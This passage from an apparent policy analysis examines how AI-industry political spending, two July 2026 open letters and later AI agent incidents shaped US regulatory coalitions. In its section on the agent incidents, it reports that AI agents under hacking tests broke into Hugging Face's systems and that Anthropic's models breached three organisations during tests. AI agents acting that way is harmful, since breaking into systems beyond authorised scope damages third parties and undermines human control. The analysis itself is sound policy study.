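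A split among supporters of regulation is better evidence that worldviews divide coalitions. Guardrails Alliance, founded in June 2026, campaigns against candidates backed by the AI industry. If Anthropic's money counts as industry backing, those would include many of the candidates Public First supports. In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a challenger from the left. An egalitarian who distrusts big companies would probably prefer Guardrails Alliance, while someone who wants competent supervision of the industry would probably prefer Public First. Nobody has surveyed either group's donors or staff, so this explanation of the split is only a suggestion.

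The number of winners each network backed is a poor measure of its influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee and the model for these networks, claimed to have picked the winner in about 92 percent of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also put much of its money into safe seats, so most of its 41 winners would have won anyway.

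Money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and endorsed state AI rules. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries in Congress, called for "federal guardrails". In South Carolina, the network and a closely linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Senator Darline Graham, who lost a seat that Republicans had thought safe.

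Public hostility seems to have constrained the spenders more than their spending constrained politicians. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape several important races. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Sledge found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries but that, by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. After the Bores race, Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million because so many OpenAI employees objected. Those employees had a financial stake in the company but opposed a campaign meant to help it, which simple self-interest does not explain well.

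Leading the Future can get some of what it wants without winning arguments. Its spokesman said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will have 56, so a few senators friendly to the group could block a bill that most of the public supports. The dispute between the committees is largely about pre-emption, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and few voters choose a candidate on that issue.

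### Two letters in July 2026

In the summer of 2026, cheap and capable open-weight models from Chinese companies led some people in Washington to talk of banning open models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, published a letter urging the government not to ban them. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Red Hat. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy scholars, noted that Anthropic did not. A second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared within days. According to the same group, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed it, asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

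Commercial interest explains most of the first letter. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, open or closed. Microsoft, IBM and IBM's subsidiary Red Hat sell services to companies that want to run models they choose themselves. Anthropic makes its money by selling access to closed models, and its executives had privately warned officials that Chinese firms were copying American models by training on their output. So a restriction on open weights would hurt most of the signers and help Anthropic.

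Google is harder to explain, because it signed even though it sells access to a closed frontier model. But it also publishes smaller open models and rents out computers, so it has interests on both sides.

Cultural theory is hard to apply to this dispute because, as noted earlier, egalitarians have grounds both to publish weights and to withhold them. The best worldview explanation for Anthropic's absence is that its leaders think the world is fragile and may not survive an irreversible release. Anthropic's 2025 request for export restrictions on some model weights fits that explanation, but it also fits the commercial one. A case in which openness helped Anthropic's business and its leaders still opposed it would help separate the two, but none has come up.

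The second letter is harder to explain by interests. Many of the AI company employees who signed it presumably hold shares that would lose value if development slowed. Interests could still explain why they signed, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would keep the leading companies ahead, and the signers mostly asked for research and tools, which require no sacrifice from them yet. I find this less convincing, since a signer could have protected the value of those shares by saying nothing.

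The signers' stated reason is a prediction that AI capabilities may advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They work closest to the technology, so their expectations are the most natural explanation for why they signed. Without a count of those who declined, the signatures can't show whether most of their colleagues agree, since people who expected no danger had no reason to sign.

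The Internet Governance Project considers it incoherent to ask for global pacing, which would need China's cooperation, while trying to deny China advanced chips. Its post also says that Anthropic signed the second letter, although it describes the signers as individual employees, whose views need not be the company's.

### After the agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

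In the Advocacy Coalition Framework, these are internal shocks. The four explanations predict different reactions, and the important distinction is between changing sides and only asking for more than before.

| Actor | Before the incidents | From September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Called for mandatory national rules |
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53 (2025) | Called on the industry to pace development |
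| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown |
| White House | Minimal national standard (March), voluntary review of models before release (June) | Voluntary accord with six companies |
| Schruers's trade association | One national standard | One national standard |
| Trahan | Three-year pre-emption (June) | Stricter state laws to survive, more incident reporting (November) |

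OpenAI made the most striking change. It called for mandatory national AI safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three days later Amodei published an essay asking the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress and promising to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would match the promise, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

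Self-interest is a strong explanation for OpenAI's move. Its agents had caused the worst of the incidents, and Senator Hawley opened an investigation of the company the same week, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company in that position gains by asking for rules before someone else writes them. National rules might also displace state ones, which the industry had wanted since the moratorium. OpenAI's Altman had also asked the Senate for regulation in 2023, while the company was lobbying to soften the EU's AI Act, according to press reports that Tallberg and colleagues cite.

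That history also supports the best explanation based on worldview. OpenAI's leaders may have always thought that a national authority should supervise the few companies able to build frontier models, and that state legislatures should stay out of it. If so, their opposition to SB 1047 and their call for federal rules come from one fairly hierarchical outlook, and the incidents would have made them more insistent without changing what they wanted. But OpenAI's president gave money to a network that wanted light federal rules, which undermines this explanation. Although he gave it in his own name, it is hard to treat his views as irrelevant to those of the company's leadership.

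Anthropic changed what it asked for but stayed on the same side. Self-interest could explain this, given its three breaches and the advantage that a shared slowdown gives to companies already ahead. Belief could also explain it, since Anthropic had warned of such misuse since 2024 and now had evidence. The essay and the incidents don't show whether this belief is a worldview or a forecast. I think it is more likely a forecast, because Amodei's argument depends on how fast the technology is moving.

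The two companies with the most embarrassing incidents moved in the same direction, as the explanation from expectations predicts, but they also had the most to lose from lawsuits and investigations. A better test would be a developer that saw the same evidence but had no incident of its own, and Meta comes closest. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay of one of Meta's models over safety concerns but implied that the industry didn't need to slow down. He seems to have drawn a conclusion about Meta's model but not about the need for a common rule.

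The White House had begun to move earlier, so its record doesn't divide simply into before and after. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking developers to give federal agencies access to frontier models for up to 30 days before a wider release. The order disclaimed any intention to license models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the department lifted the controls at the end of the month. The Internet Governance Project traces Trump's order to one Anthropic model's ability to find weaknesses in software, which fits Frazier's account of the administration's shift.

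After the July incidents, Trump's language became more hostile to rules. By mid-September he was saying that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

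The accord relies on audits that companies agree to and arrange for themselves, which is close to what cultural theory says an individualist can accept. That form suits an administration that dislikes regulation, and it suits the companies' interests equally well because nobody can enforce the accord. Anthropic and Meta both signed, but that doesn't mean they now agree, since a company risks little by making a promise without penalties, whether it wants binding rules or hopes to avoid them.

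On the whole, the coalitions changed their demands but kept the same members. Leading the Future said after the election that it would keep spending in 2028, and Schruers was still asking for one national standard in December. Sanders's ally Greg Casar, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, called on the new House majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". The worldview explanation would predict this, since his side usually blames billionaires.

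OpenAI is the only possible defector. It has asked for national rules, but the public record doesn't show it endorsing a bill that would leave stricter state laws in force. Among the new arrivals, more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI safety caucus that plans to investigate incidents, and a business group, the Leadership Now Project, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, Lau and colleagues report. Nobody seems to have recorded the new arrivals' positions before the summer, so they may have held them all along.

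The November elections make the later changes hard to interpret. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Both changes look like responses to the incidents or to the advances behind them. The bill's protection for stricter state laws seems to result from the Democratic victory. If the bill reaches a vote with its audits intact, the six companies will have to say whether they accept a legal requirement to do what they have already promised.
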